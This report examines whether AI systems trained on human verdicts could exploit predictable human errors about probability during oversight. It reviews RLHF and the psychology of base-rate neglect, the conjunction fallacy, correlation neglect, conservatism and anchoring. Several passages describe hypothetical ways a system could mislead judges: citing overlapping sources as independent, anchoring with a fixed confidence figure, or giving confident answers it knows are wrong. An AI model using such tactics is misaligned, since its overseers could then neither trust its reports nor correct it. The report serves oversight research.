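# Could AI systems exploit predictable human errors about probability during oversight?

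## How human verdicts steer an AI system

Developers rely on human judgement to train AI systems and to check them. People read the answers, summaries or programs a system produces and say which they prefer, or whether they see a mistake. Developers then turn these verdicts into a training signal, or use them to decide whether the system is fit for release. In this report, a judge is anyone who gives such verdicts, including a model that stands in for a person, and oversight is the checking of outputs by judges, in training or in use.

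Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people misjudge probability in predictable ways. They give too little weight to how common something is, overestimate the likelihood of detailed stories, and count the same evidence twice. An AI system whose training rewards favourable verdicts might come to exploit these errors. Whether it could, and whether that would require anything like intent, depends first on how human verdicts are used in its training.

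### From verdicts to a training signal

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human ratings scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documented each step for InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI built from GPT-3.

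OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

From these comparisons the team trained the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers have a precise meaning in terms of odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it fails to occur. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, then

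r(A) − r(B) = the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A to B.

A difference of 0 means even odds that the judge picks A. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 means a chance of about 88 per cent.

In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, and the reward model, instead of people, scored the answers. An algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors.

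Human verdicts can change a model's answers considerably. Judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward doesn't measure truth directly, so an answer's accuracy affects its score only to the extent that judges notice and value it. They often did, and InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt. But the judges' other preferences may have affected the model too. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told judges to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led judges to favour answers that hedged and the reward model to learn that preference. This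 is a guess about a few examples, and the team did not measure the effect. If the guess is right, the judges' preference for hedging changed how the system expresses uncertainty.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, and in many other areas a language model supplies the verdicts. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Human verdicts remain important where no program can check the result and where developers do not want another model to set the standard, but in those cases the judge also has the least evidence to rely on.

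### Judging an answer one cannot check

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. One example, from *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Another, from Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a legal contract of several thousand pages that would take even expert lawyers a very long time to verify.

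A judge in this position still has evidence of a kind. The explanation hangs together or it does not; the tone is sure or hesitant; the few details within the judge's knowledge turn out right or wrong. None of this settles the matter, so the judge has to estimate how probable it is that the answer is correct, and the verdict follows from the estimate. The standard for such estimates is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads

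posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is how common correct answers are in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is correct than if it is wrong. After seeing the evidence, the judge should hold the posterior odds that the answer is correct.

Suppose a system solves one in five difficult problems, so the prior odds that a given solution is correct are 1 to 4. Suppose also that it gives a clear, confident explanation with 90 per cent of its correct solutions and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. A judge who sees such an explanation should move to odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent, so the solution is still more likely wrong than right. A judge who forgets the base rate and starts from even odds reaches 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and approves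 the solution. A judge who remembers the base rate but treats a restatement of the explanation as a second piece of evidence multiplies by 3 again, reaches 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent, and also approves it.

Training also changes the population of outputs that the likelihood ratio of 3 describes. If judges reward clear and confident explanations, wrong solutions will come to have them too. Once 90 per cent of wrong solutions do, the likelihood ratio is 1, so such an explanation carries no information and the probability that the solution is correct falls back to the base rate of 20 per cent. A judge who applied the rule correctly but kept using the old ratio would then be overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. Judges therefore need up-to-date figures as well as the right rule, and these figures are hard to get in oversight because nobody has checked most of the answers.

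### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Random errors differ between judges, because one is too generous, another too strict and a third tired, so they tend to cancel out when judgments are averaged. If the judges err independently, the scatter of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Systematic errors lean the same way across judges or occasions, so averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose judges estimate, on average, a 75 per cent probability for the solution whose true probability was 43 per cent, with individual estimates typically 20 points to either side. Averaging the estimates of a hundred independent judges reduces the scatter from 20 points to 2, but the average stays near 75 per cent, about 32 points too high.

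Voting can make the error worse. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which implies that majority voting turns weakly good judgement into strong judgement and makes weakly bad judgement worse. If each of 101 independent judges has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a misleading argument lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Repeated panels would then nearly always reach the same wrong verdict, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

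In RLHF, the reward model does the averaging across human judges. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so no panel voted on them. The reward model pools the verdicts instead, because it fits one function to tens of thousands of them. Given enough data, the mistakes peculiar to individual contractors largely cancel out, but the model learns any leaning the contractors share. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tried to predict the verdicts of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose verdicts had been used in training. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so most of what the models had learned also applied to new contractors. This suggests that individual quirks had limited influence, but the test cannot separate shared good sense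 from shared error, because both carry over to new contractors equally well.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while verdicts from models are "low-noise and high-bias", which seems to make human judges the safer choice. "Low-bias" is best read as low compared with models, because the same book lists several biases that preference data passes on to models, including a preference for long answers and for agreement with what the user already believes. Replacing human judges with a model to escape human error can still leave bias in the verdicts. A model that gives the same verdict every time has little noise to average away, and it applies any bias it has to every output.

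### Two senses of "exploit"

The claim that an AI system exploits a judge's error can mean two quite different things, which call for different evidence.

In the weaker sense, training selects for whatever judges overrate. Suppose that two kinds of answer are equally accurate, but one contains vivid detail and judges prefer it 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will score the detailed kind about 0.4 higher, on a scale where a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent preference. Optimisation then makes detailed answers more frequent for as long as the difference lasts and nothing outweighs it. This can happen without the system representing either the judge or the truth. Irving and Askell (2019) distinguished misleading behaviour from intentional deception, since a system that learns from people's verdicts may have no concept of truth beyond whichever answers those people rate highest.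 In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they see, so the others remain.

In a more familiar failure of RLHF, an output scores highly because the reward model mispredicts the judges, who would reject the output if they saw it. Collecting new verdicts exposes this failure, and a better reward model fixes it. The problem is harder to fix when the reward model has correctly predicted a mistaken verdict, because new verdicts from similar judges confirm the mistake and a more accurate reward model reproduces it more faithfully. Errors about probability cause this harder problem whenever judges share them.

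In the stronger sense, the system represents the judge's error and uses it deliberately. It estimates both which answer is right and what the judge will believe, and chooses its output based on the difference. Shah and colleagues give such a case as their example of misalignment, in which a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although it "knows" that they are incorrect. They use "knows" very broadly and include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so their category also covers some cases between the two senses.

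A record of training verdicts may look the same whether training has selected for answers that benefit from judges' errors or the system models its judge, since the same answers earn the same rewards. The two would differ under changed conditions. Selection can only lead a system to exploit errors that were rewarded in training, or similar ones. A system that models its judge could exploit an error without ever having been rewarded for it, perhaps one it had met in a psychology textbook, and could avoid the tactic with a judge who would recognize it. Evidence that training pushes systems towards what judges overrate is therefore evidence only of the weaker kind of exploitation, through selection. That is still enough to cause concern, because a wrong answer that wins approval does damage whether or not the system registered that it was wrong.

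### Who has raised the question

Irving and Askell raised this problem with social scientists before language models were good enough to test it. They assumed that people asked directly for a verdict answer mostly by quick intuition, with all its biases. A judge picked at random, they wrote, might be open to convincing but fallacious reasoning, "leading AI to employ such reasoning". Much of their essay concerns debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. They distinguish debaters who learn to help the judge from debaters who learn to "exploit the judge's weaknesses". They list debates on statistical or probabilistic questions among the tasks worth trying, and ask whether these would make it "too easy to lie with statistics". They left that question to experiments and proposed that people play the debaters until machines could.

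By 2025 a large developer had included this concern in its plans, in which Shah and colleagues devote a section to human biases. The section starts from the fact that RLHF optimises a system to produce what raters endorse, while people often endorse things they would reject on reflection. The best-documented example it gives is length. Raters value informative answers, which tend to be long, and a tired rater may fall back on the rule that longer is better. This strengthens the correlation between length and ratings that the reward model then exploits, in the weaker sense of the word. The section also names other biases that could affect raters, such as undue weight on what comes first or last, a tendency to agree, and favour for views like one's own. The list includes no errors about probability, although the section cites the 1974 paper in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel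 Kahneman described several. Shah and colleagues do not treat the list as complete, and they expect that new biases may become relevant as the rating task gets harder.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made this problem a separate research topic. Its alignment team published an agenda on 7 May 2025, and a week later Irving published a post on "dodging systematic human errors" in scalable oversight. UK AISI lists "systematic cognitive biases, reasoning flaws, moral blind spots" among the ways people can introduce systematic error into a training signal, and asks how to design evaluations that let through as little of that error as possible. It assumes that each output has a real quality which someone could in principle discover, and that the system knows more about the task than its judges do. The first assumption allows a wrong verdict to be called an error rather than a difference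 in taste. The institute wants researchers to test remedies that include pooling the verdicts of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones. By the arithmetic above, pooling alone reduces only scatter. Weighting by confidence could also reduce a shared error, but only if the judges who make it are less confident than those who do not.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the most direct link between RLHF and the psychology of probability. It argues that standard RLHF treats all human judgements as equally reliable, so biases in those judgements become embedded in the reward model, and the systems trained on it may reproduce or amplify them. The introduction illustrates such a bias with the Linda problem, a puzzle in which many people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

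## The probability errors in question

The Linda problem comes from a body of research, begun in the 1960s, that compares people's estimates of probability with the answers that the rules of probability require. Five errors from that research bear on oversight: base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, correlation neglect, conservatism and anchoring. A formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 describes several of them. It is Bayes' rule with two exponents added:

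posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (prior odds)^a.

The exponent a measures how much weight a person gives to the base rate, and b how much they give to the evidence. When both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the person neglects the base rate, and if a is 0, the base rate has no effect on the answer. If b is below 1, the person is conservative and moves less than the evidence warrants; if b is above 1, the person over-reacts to it. An exponent of one half turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) uses this formula to organise half a century of experiments. It treats the exponents as descriptions of people's answers, not as fixed traits, because their values change with the problem.

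### Base-rate neglect

People who neglect base rates give them less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the classic demonstration in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 volunteers that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, a married man of 45 with no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

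Nobody knows exactly how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering, but the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when one compares their odds. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the group with many engineers as in the group with few. The average estimates were 55 per cent in the group with many and 50 per cent in the group with few, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. In Grether's formula, that corresponds to a value of about 0.12 for a.

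The participants had understood the base rates. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a person they did not describe, the two groups correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent. But when they described a man called Dick in terms that fitted both professions equally well, the median answer was 50 per cent in both groups, which suggests that participants ignored the base rate once they had a description, even an uninformative one. According to Benjamin, later researchers have repeated the result for Jack many times, though their participants usually gave the base rate some weight. The result for Dick is less reliable, since in several experiments people who read an uninformative description kept to the base rate.

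In another well-known puzzle, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that the witness names the right colour 80 per cent of the time in such conditions. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Green" if the cab was Green (80 per cent) as if it was Blue (20 per cent), so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are therefore 60 to 85, a probability of 41 per cent, so the cab is more likely to have been Blue than Green. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, the most common answer, from 36 per cent of them, was 80 per cent, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. About one in ten gave an answer close to 41 per cent.

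Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant to the case than the other evidence. Small changes to the story support this. Far fewer people ignored the base rate when Tversky and Kahneman told them that 85 per cent of the city's cab accidents involve Blue cabs, which suggests that Blue drivers are careless. Neglect also largely disappeared when the witness had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom, which 80 per cent of Green cabs and 20 per cent of Blue cabs had.

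An AI system that monitors a company's network could present a judge with the same problem. Suppose it reports that a login matches a pattern found in 99 per cent of intrusions and only 1 per cent of ordinary logins, and concludes that an intruder has almost certainly taken over the account. Both figures may be correct, in which case a judge who checked them would find no mistake in them. But if one login in 1,000 is an intrusion, the prior odds are 1 to 999, the likelihood ratio is 99, and the probability that this login is an intrusion is only about 9 per cent.

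### The conjunction fallacy

Two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone, because whenever both are true, each one is true. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which describes Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second.

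Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to what they named the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. A group of 88 students ranked eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical person each one described. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with other participants' rankings by probability. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability.

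Underweighting the base rate can produce the same result. Suppose one bank teller in ten is an active feminist, and Linda's description fits feminist tellers five times as often as it fits tellers in general. The better fit multiplies the probability by 5 and the rarity divides it by 10, so "feminist bank teller" is half as probable as "bank teller". Someone who gives the base rate half its proper weight (a = 0.5) divides by the square root of 10, about 3.2, and judges "feminist bank teller" to be about 1.6 times as probable as "bank teller". Benjamin describes a 2018 model by Zhao that derives both errors from judgements of similarity in this way.

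An explanation with many steps can be improbable even when each step is likely. If it has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the whole explanation has about a 33 per cent chance of being true (0.8 to the fifth power). For the whole to reach 80 per cent, each step would need a probability of nearly 96 per cent. A judge who gives the 33 per cent explanation a probability of 70 per cent greatly overrates it, but does not strictly commit the conjunction fallacy, which would mean rating the explanation as more probable than one of its steps.

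Suppose a judge asks an AI system why a payment service failed overnight. A short answer is that a software update caused the failure. A longer one is that the update changed a date format, the new format flooded a log with errors, the log filled the disk, and the full disk stopped the database that payments depend on. The longer answer looks like the better diagnosis, but it cannot be more probable, because it is a special case of the shorter one. Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable, since a system that has read the logs can usually give more detail than one that has not. It is a mistake when the system would give the same detail without reading them.

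### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence that share a source as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, designed an experiment to isolate it. Four computers, A to D, made independent and equally reliable guesses at a hidden number, which participants had to estimate. In one round the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0. A control group saw these four numbers, whose average, 7.75, is the best estimate. The other group saw A's guess directly, but saw the other three only after intermediaries had averaged each one with A's, so their numbers were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

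The participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could undo the averaging. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives the original 9. Anyone who did this for all three reports had the same information as the control group and should have reached the same 7.75. Averaging the four visible numbers instead gave 9.88, because A's guess then counted for 62.5 per cent of the estimate rather than 25 per cent.

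Enke and Zimmermann had 47 participants in each group and measured each person's neglect over ten such rounds. On their scale, 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer of someone who takes every report at face value. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group. A statistical model that sorted participants into two types put about 17 per cent close to the correct answer and the rest at an average of 0.79. The answers didn't improve over the ten rounds, and the median was still 0.65 when the stakes were tripled.

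Enke and Zimmermann found the error with abstract numbers and also when people forecast German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts overlapped. It persisted in an experimental market, where it pushed prices too high or too low depending on the direction of the repeated guess. However, the error depended on the task's complexity, and the median participant made no error in a simplified version. In the 2019 published version of their paper, Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people had the arithmetic they needed but approached a moderately complex problem in the wrong way.

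In these experiments, chance decided whether the repeated guess was too high or too low, so people who neglected the overlap were still right on average. In the round described above, the hidden number was 10, and the mistaken answer of 9.88 was closer to it than the correct one. An AI system that chooses which evidence to repeat removes this protection. Suppose it supports a claim with a company's press release and three news articles based on that release. If the release is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, a judge who started from even odds should end at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A judge who counts four independent sources multiplies by 3 four times and reaches 81 to 1, or 99 per cent. In Grether's formula, this judge has a b of 4.

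### Conservatism

Conservatism is the tendency to change a belief less than the evidence warrants. The standard example, which Benjamin takes from a 1968 article by the psychologist Ward Edwards, uses two bags of poker chips. In one bag 70 per cent of the chips are red and 30 per cent blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four extra red chips therefore raise the odds from even to (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97 per cent. Edwards reported that most people put the probability at 70 or 80 per cent.

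Dozens of experiments with real draws have since produced the same pattern. Kahneman and Tversky identified part of the reason in 1972, using decks in which either two-thirds or one-third of the cards carried a mark. When 4 of 6 cards drawn had the mark, the probability that they came from the mostly marked deck was 80 per cent. With 8 of 12 it was 94 per cent, and with 40 of 60 it was 99.9999 per cent. Participants' median estimates were 68, 70 and 70 per cent. They had responded to the proportion of marked cards, which was two-thirds each time, and hardly at all to the number of cards drawn. In most other experiments, people have taken some account of the amount of evidence, but too little.

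This error can help a system that is open about the evidence against its recommendation. Suppose an AI system recommends a supplier and reports that 8 of 12 independent spot checks failed. If checks fail 70 per cent of the time with a bad supplier and 30 per cent of the time with a good one, a judge who started from even odds should now put the odds that the supplier is bad at about 30 to 1. A conservative judge puts them at about 3 to 1. The system then presents evidence in the supplier's favour with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the judge gives it full weight, the judge's odds that the supplier is bad fall to 3 to 4 and the judge accepts the recommendation, although the correct odds are still more than 7 to 1.

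### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, even when it carries no information. In their 1974 paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. The wheel stopped at 10 for one group and at 65 for the other. Participants first said whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65.

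Grether's formula cannot describe this error, because an uninformative number has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little, and they applied the idea to chains of events as well. Most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red (a 48 per cent chance) rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50 per cent chance). They had apparently started from 90 per cent and not lowered it enough. Someone judging a five-step explanation may make the same mistake by starting from the 80 per cent probability of a single step.

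An AI system could supply an anchor by ending every answer, right or wrong, with the statement that it is 95 per cent confident. The statement would then be no evidence that an answer is correct, but a judge who reads it before estimating the probability that the answer is correct will still tend to give a higher figure than one who has not.

Models that stand in for human judges may share some of these tendencies. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on scenarios that covered base rates, anchoring and two errors in decision-making. Each scenario appeared once with a feature meant to trigger the error and once without it. The trigger moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o-mini, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems developers now use as judges.

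### When people under-react and when they over-react

Base-rate neglect and conservatism seem to contradict each other, because people give the evidence too much weight in the taxicab problem and too little with the poker chips. Kahneman has recalled that he heard Tversky lecture on conservatism in the late 1960s and doubted it, because people so often jump to conclusions in everyday life. As the two men's work became influential, most psychologists lost interest in conservatism and some came to doubt the older experiments.

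Grether's formula resolves the contradiction because both exponents can be below 1 at the same time. Benjamin estimated the exponents from 16 papers in which people saw all the evidence at once. For studies in which people saw the evidence piece by piece, he averaged the published estimates.

| How people saw the evidence | b (weight on evidence) | a (weight on base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
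| All at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| A single piece only | 0.70 | no separate estimate |
| Piece by piece | 0.53 | 0.88 |

No single row describes how people in general judge probability. The figure of 0.20 is low partly because it includes problems with a lot of evidence, where the correct answer is close to certainty but people's estimates stay far from it. Individuals also differ from the averages. In several of the piece-by-piece studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their estimate after a new piece of evidence.

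The taxicab problem shows how the two exponents work together. Suppose a person has a b of 0.70, the value for a single piece of evidence, and an a of 0.60. When the witness says the cab was Green, this person puts the probability that it was Green at 48 per cent, but the correct answer is 41. If the witness had said Blue, the correct probability that the cab was Blue would have been 96 per cent, and this person would say 88. The same weights therefore make this person over-react to evidence that contradicts a strong base rate and under-react to evidence that agrees with it.

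Benjamin concludes that people mostly update their beliefs too little, but update too much when the evidence is weak or opposes a strong base rate. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare two hypotheses using the results of twelve draws. Under the first hypothesis, each draw had a 60 per cent chance of success. When the rival hypothesis put that chance at 25 per cent, nine successes made the first hypothesis 99.8 per cent probable, but the median answer was 80 per cent. When the rival put it at 50 per cent, the correct answer for nine successes fell to 72 per cent, but the median answer fell only to 75. People had looked at how well the evidence fitted the first hypothesis and paid little attention to how well it fitted the other.

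A judge who reasons this way will not ask how often wrong solutions also come with clear, confident explanations, and so will not notice when training has made this more common.

People may also overreact to evidence that supports what they already believe. This bias works against base-rate neglect, and Benjamin knew of no experiment that had measured how the two combine. He suspected that this bias has the larger effect when the prior odds are near even, and that base-rate neglect does when they are extreme.

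When the prior odds are extreme, supporting evidence can make people less confident in a hypothesis. In another of Griffin and Tversky's problems, a hypothesis started at 90 per cent and six draws out of ten then favoured it, which should have raised it to 95 per cent. The median answer was 70 per cent. The new evidence led people to discount the base rate and was too weak to offset this. A truthful system could therefore reduce a judge's confidence in a well-established claim by adding a weak argument for it.

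The order of the evidence matters for a similar reason. If a person updates after each piece, earlier evidence becomes part of the prior odds, and the person discounts it again each time new evidence arrives. With an a of 0.88, the first piece keeps only about 28 per cent of its original influence after ten more. Several experiments have confirmed that the latest evidence counts for more than evidence from the middle of a sequence. Others have found that the earliest evidence counts for more. This mechanism cannot explain that result, which may occur because people interpret later evidence in light of their first impression.

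### The dispute over whether these are errors

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and other psychologists have argued that many of these results come from how experimenters word their questions. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, and "and" does not always have its logical meaning. Speakers also normally mention whatever is relevant, so someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may reasonably take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the 85 per cent made no mistake.

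Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this reading and tested it. They asked 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, so that nobody had to treat the two as alternatives, and 82 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. When they added to the first statement that it held "whether or not" Linda was an active feminist, the share fell to 57 per cent, which suggests that wording explains part of the result but not most of it. To avoid the word "probable", they asked another group which statement they would bet on to win 10 dollars, and 56 per cent chose the conjunction, which can win only if the other bet does too.

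A question about tennis gives the clearest answer to the objection about "and". In 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Björn Borg, then the dominant player, if he reached the next Wimbledon final. Seventy-two per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman then gave a separate group of 56 people a series of match records and asked which records fitted each description. Nearly all of them applied the descriptions in the logical sense, counting matches that Borg went on to win among those in which he lost the first set.

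Benjamin cites a 2004 review by Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, which concluded that the conjunction fallacy persists across many changes of wording, when people place real bets, and when the questions are about frequencies. But Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found it much less often among people who were paid for correct answers or worked in teams. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the setting, and the original 85 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a judge would make the mistake.

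Similar doubts apply to base-rate neglect. The base rate in the engineer-lawyer problem matters only if the descriptions were drawn at random from the hundred, and Kahneman and Tversky had made up at least one of them. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued that people's use of base rates depends on whether they see the problem as random sampling, and found that it varied with how the experiment presented the draw. Gigerenzer also objected to stating problems in probabilities, since many of the errors shrink when a problem gives frequencies instead, such as 15 cabs in 100. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this but replied that the errors largely remain. A 2007 review by Barbey and Sloman supports them on base rates, finding that frequencies reduce neglect but don't eliminate it.

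The objection about wording has less force for oversight than for psychology. A judge who misunderstands the question still returns a verdict, and the reward model is trained on it as if it answered the question the developer meant to ask. The objection does change the remedy, because a clearer question would help such a judge more than a lesson in probability. The objection about format also has less force for oversight. AI systems often state their evidence in percentages and rarely let a judge watch a random draw, so judges face many of the conditions in which the errors are largest.

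Gigerenzer's theoretical complaint, that "representativeness" is vague enough to fit almost any result afterwards, is harder to answer. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated it when they introduced the idea in 1972, arguing that people agree well enough about what resembles what. Researchers have since built more exact models, but these still leave open what people compare a case with, so it is difficult to predict which details will make a wrong answer convincing. This makes safeguards harder to design, but a training process that tries many answers and keeps those that judges approve could find such details without predicting them.

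A last objection is that the errors may come from habits that are sensible outside the laboratory. Winkler and Murphy argued in 1973 that evidence outside the laboratory is seldom independent, so people are usually right to treat each new item with caution. This could justify conservatism, but it fits badly with the results on correlation neglect, where people failed to discount evidence they knew overlapped. Benjamin adds that nobody has established what real-world evidence typically looks like, and that other researchers have defended a different error by assuming the opposite pattern. He advises caution about applying abstract laboratory results in practice, but counts base-rate neglect among the few errors with relatively good evidence from outside the laboratory.

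## Whether expertise, training and payment protect the judge

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students who had little to gain from a right answer and no special knowledge of the subject. A developer can instead hire doctors to judge medical answers, pay judges for accuracy and train them before they start. How much this would help depends on whether people make these errors because they aren't trying or because they don't know how to avoid them.

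### Payment

Economists have long suspected that people reason better when more money is at stake. Testing this is expensive, so Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment for *Cognitive Biases* in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer students bonuses that were large relative to their income. Each of the 1,236 participants answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of another kind with a bonus for a right answer. The bonus was set at random for each session, at either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal sum for a laboratory experiment, or 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

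The large bonus made the students try harder. They spent about 40 per cent longer on each question than students who could win the small bonus. The small bonus made almost no difference to the time students took.

In one question on base rates, 1 per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 8.3, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer. On this question and a similar one about a car accident, 11 per cent of answers came within five percentage points of the correct figure when the bonus was small, and about 8 per cent when it was large. Students offered the large bonus spent over seven minutes on the question instead of five. Fewer of them ignored the base rate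 altogether, but their answers were no closer to the correct figure on average.

Each student saw one of the two problems in percentages and the other as frequencies, with a diagram. On the frequency version, 25 per cent of answers were correct with the small bonus and about 33 per cent with the large one, a difference that could be due to chance. The results rule out a gain from the large bonus of more than 4 percentage points on the percentage version, but allow a gain of up to 18 points on the frequency version, so payment may help somewhat once the problem is easier to see.

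Payment had no visible effect on anchoring. Students first considered an anchor, a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below the anchor, and estimated the quantity. Each extra point on the anchor raised the estimate by 0.49 points with a small bonus and 0.51 with a large one. With either bonus, estimates were about 30 points higher after the high anchor than after the low one, even though the students had seen that the anchor came from their own phone number and year of birth.

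The large bonus clearly helped with only one kind of task. In one example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. With the large bonus, the share of correct answers on two such puzzles rose from 38 to 48 per cent. Enke and colleagues suggest that people can solve these puzzles once they distrust their first answer, while base-rate problems require a way of thinking that most people lack. Their data on time support this, since an extra minute of thought was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer across all the tasks. The result would have surprised many specialists. When the team asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict it, they expected on average that performance would improve by a quarter with the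 small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

The Linda problem seems more like the bat-and-ball problem. Charness and colleagues gave it to 361 students in California, some alone and some in groups whose members could talk before each chose an answer. The table shows how many committed the conjunction fallacy.

| | No payment for accuracy | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
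| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In groups of three | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy has little importance for economics. However, they told only the paid participants that the question had a correct answer, which leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the money. Being told this could by itself prompt someone to treat the Linda question as a logic problem instead of thinking about what she is like. The study also had only 16 paid groups of three.

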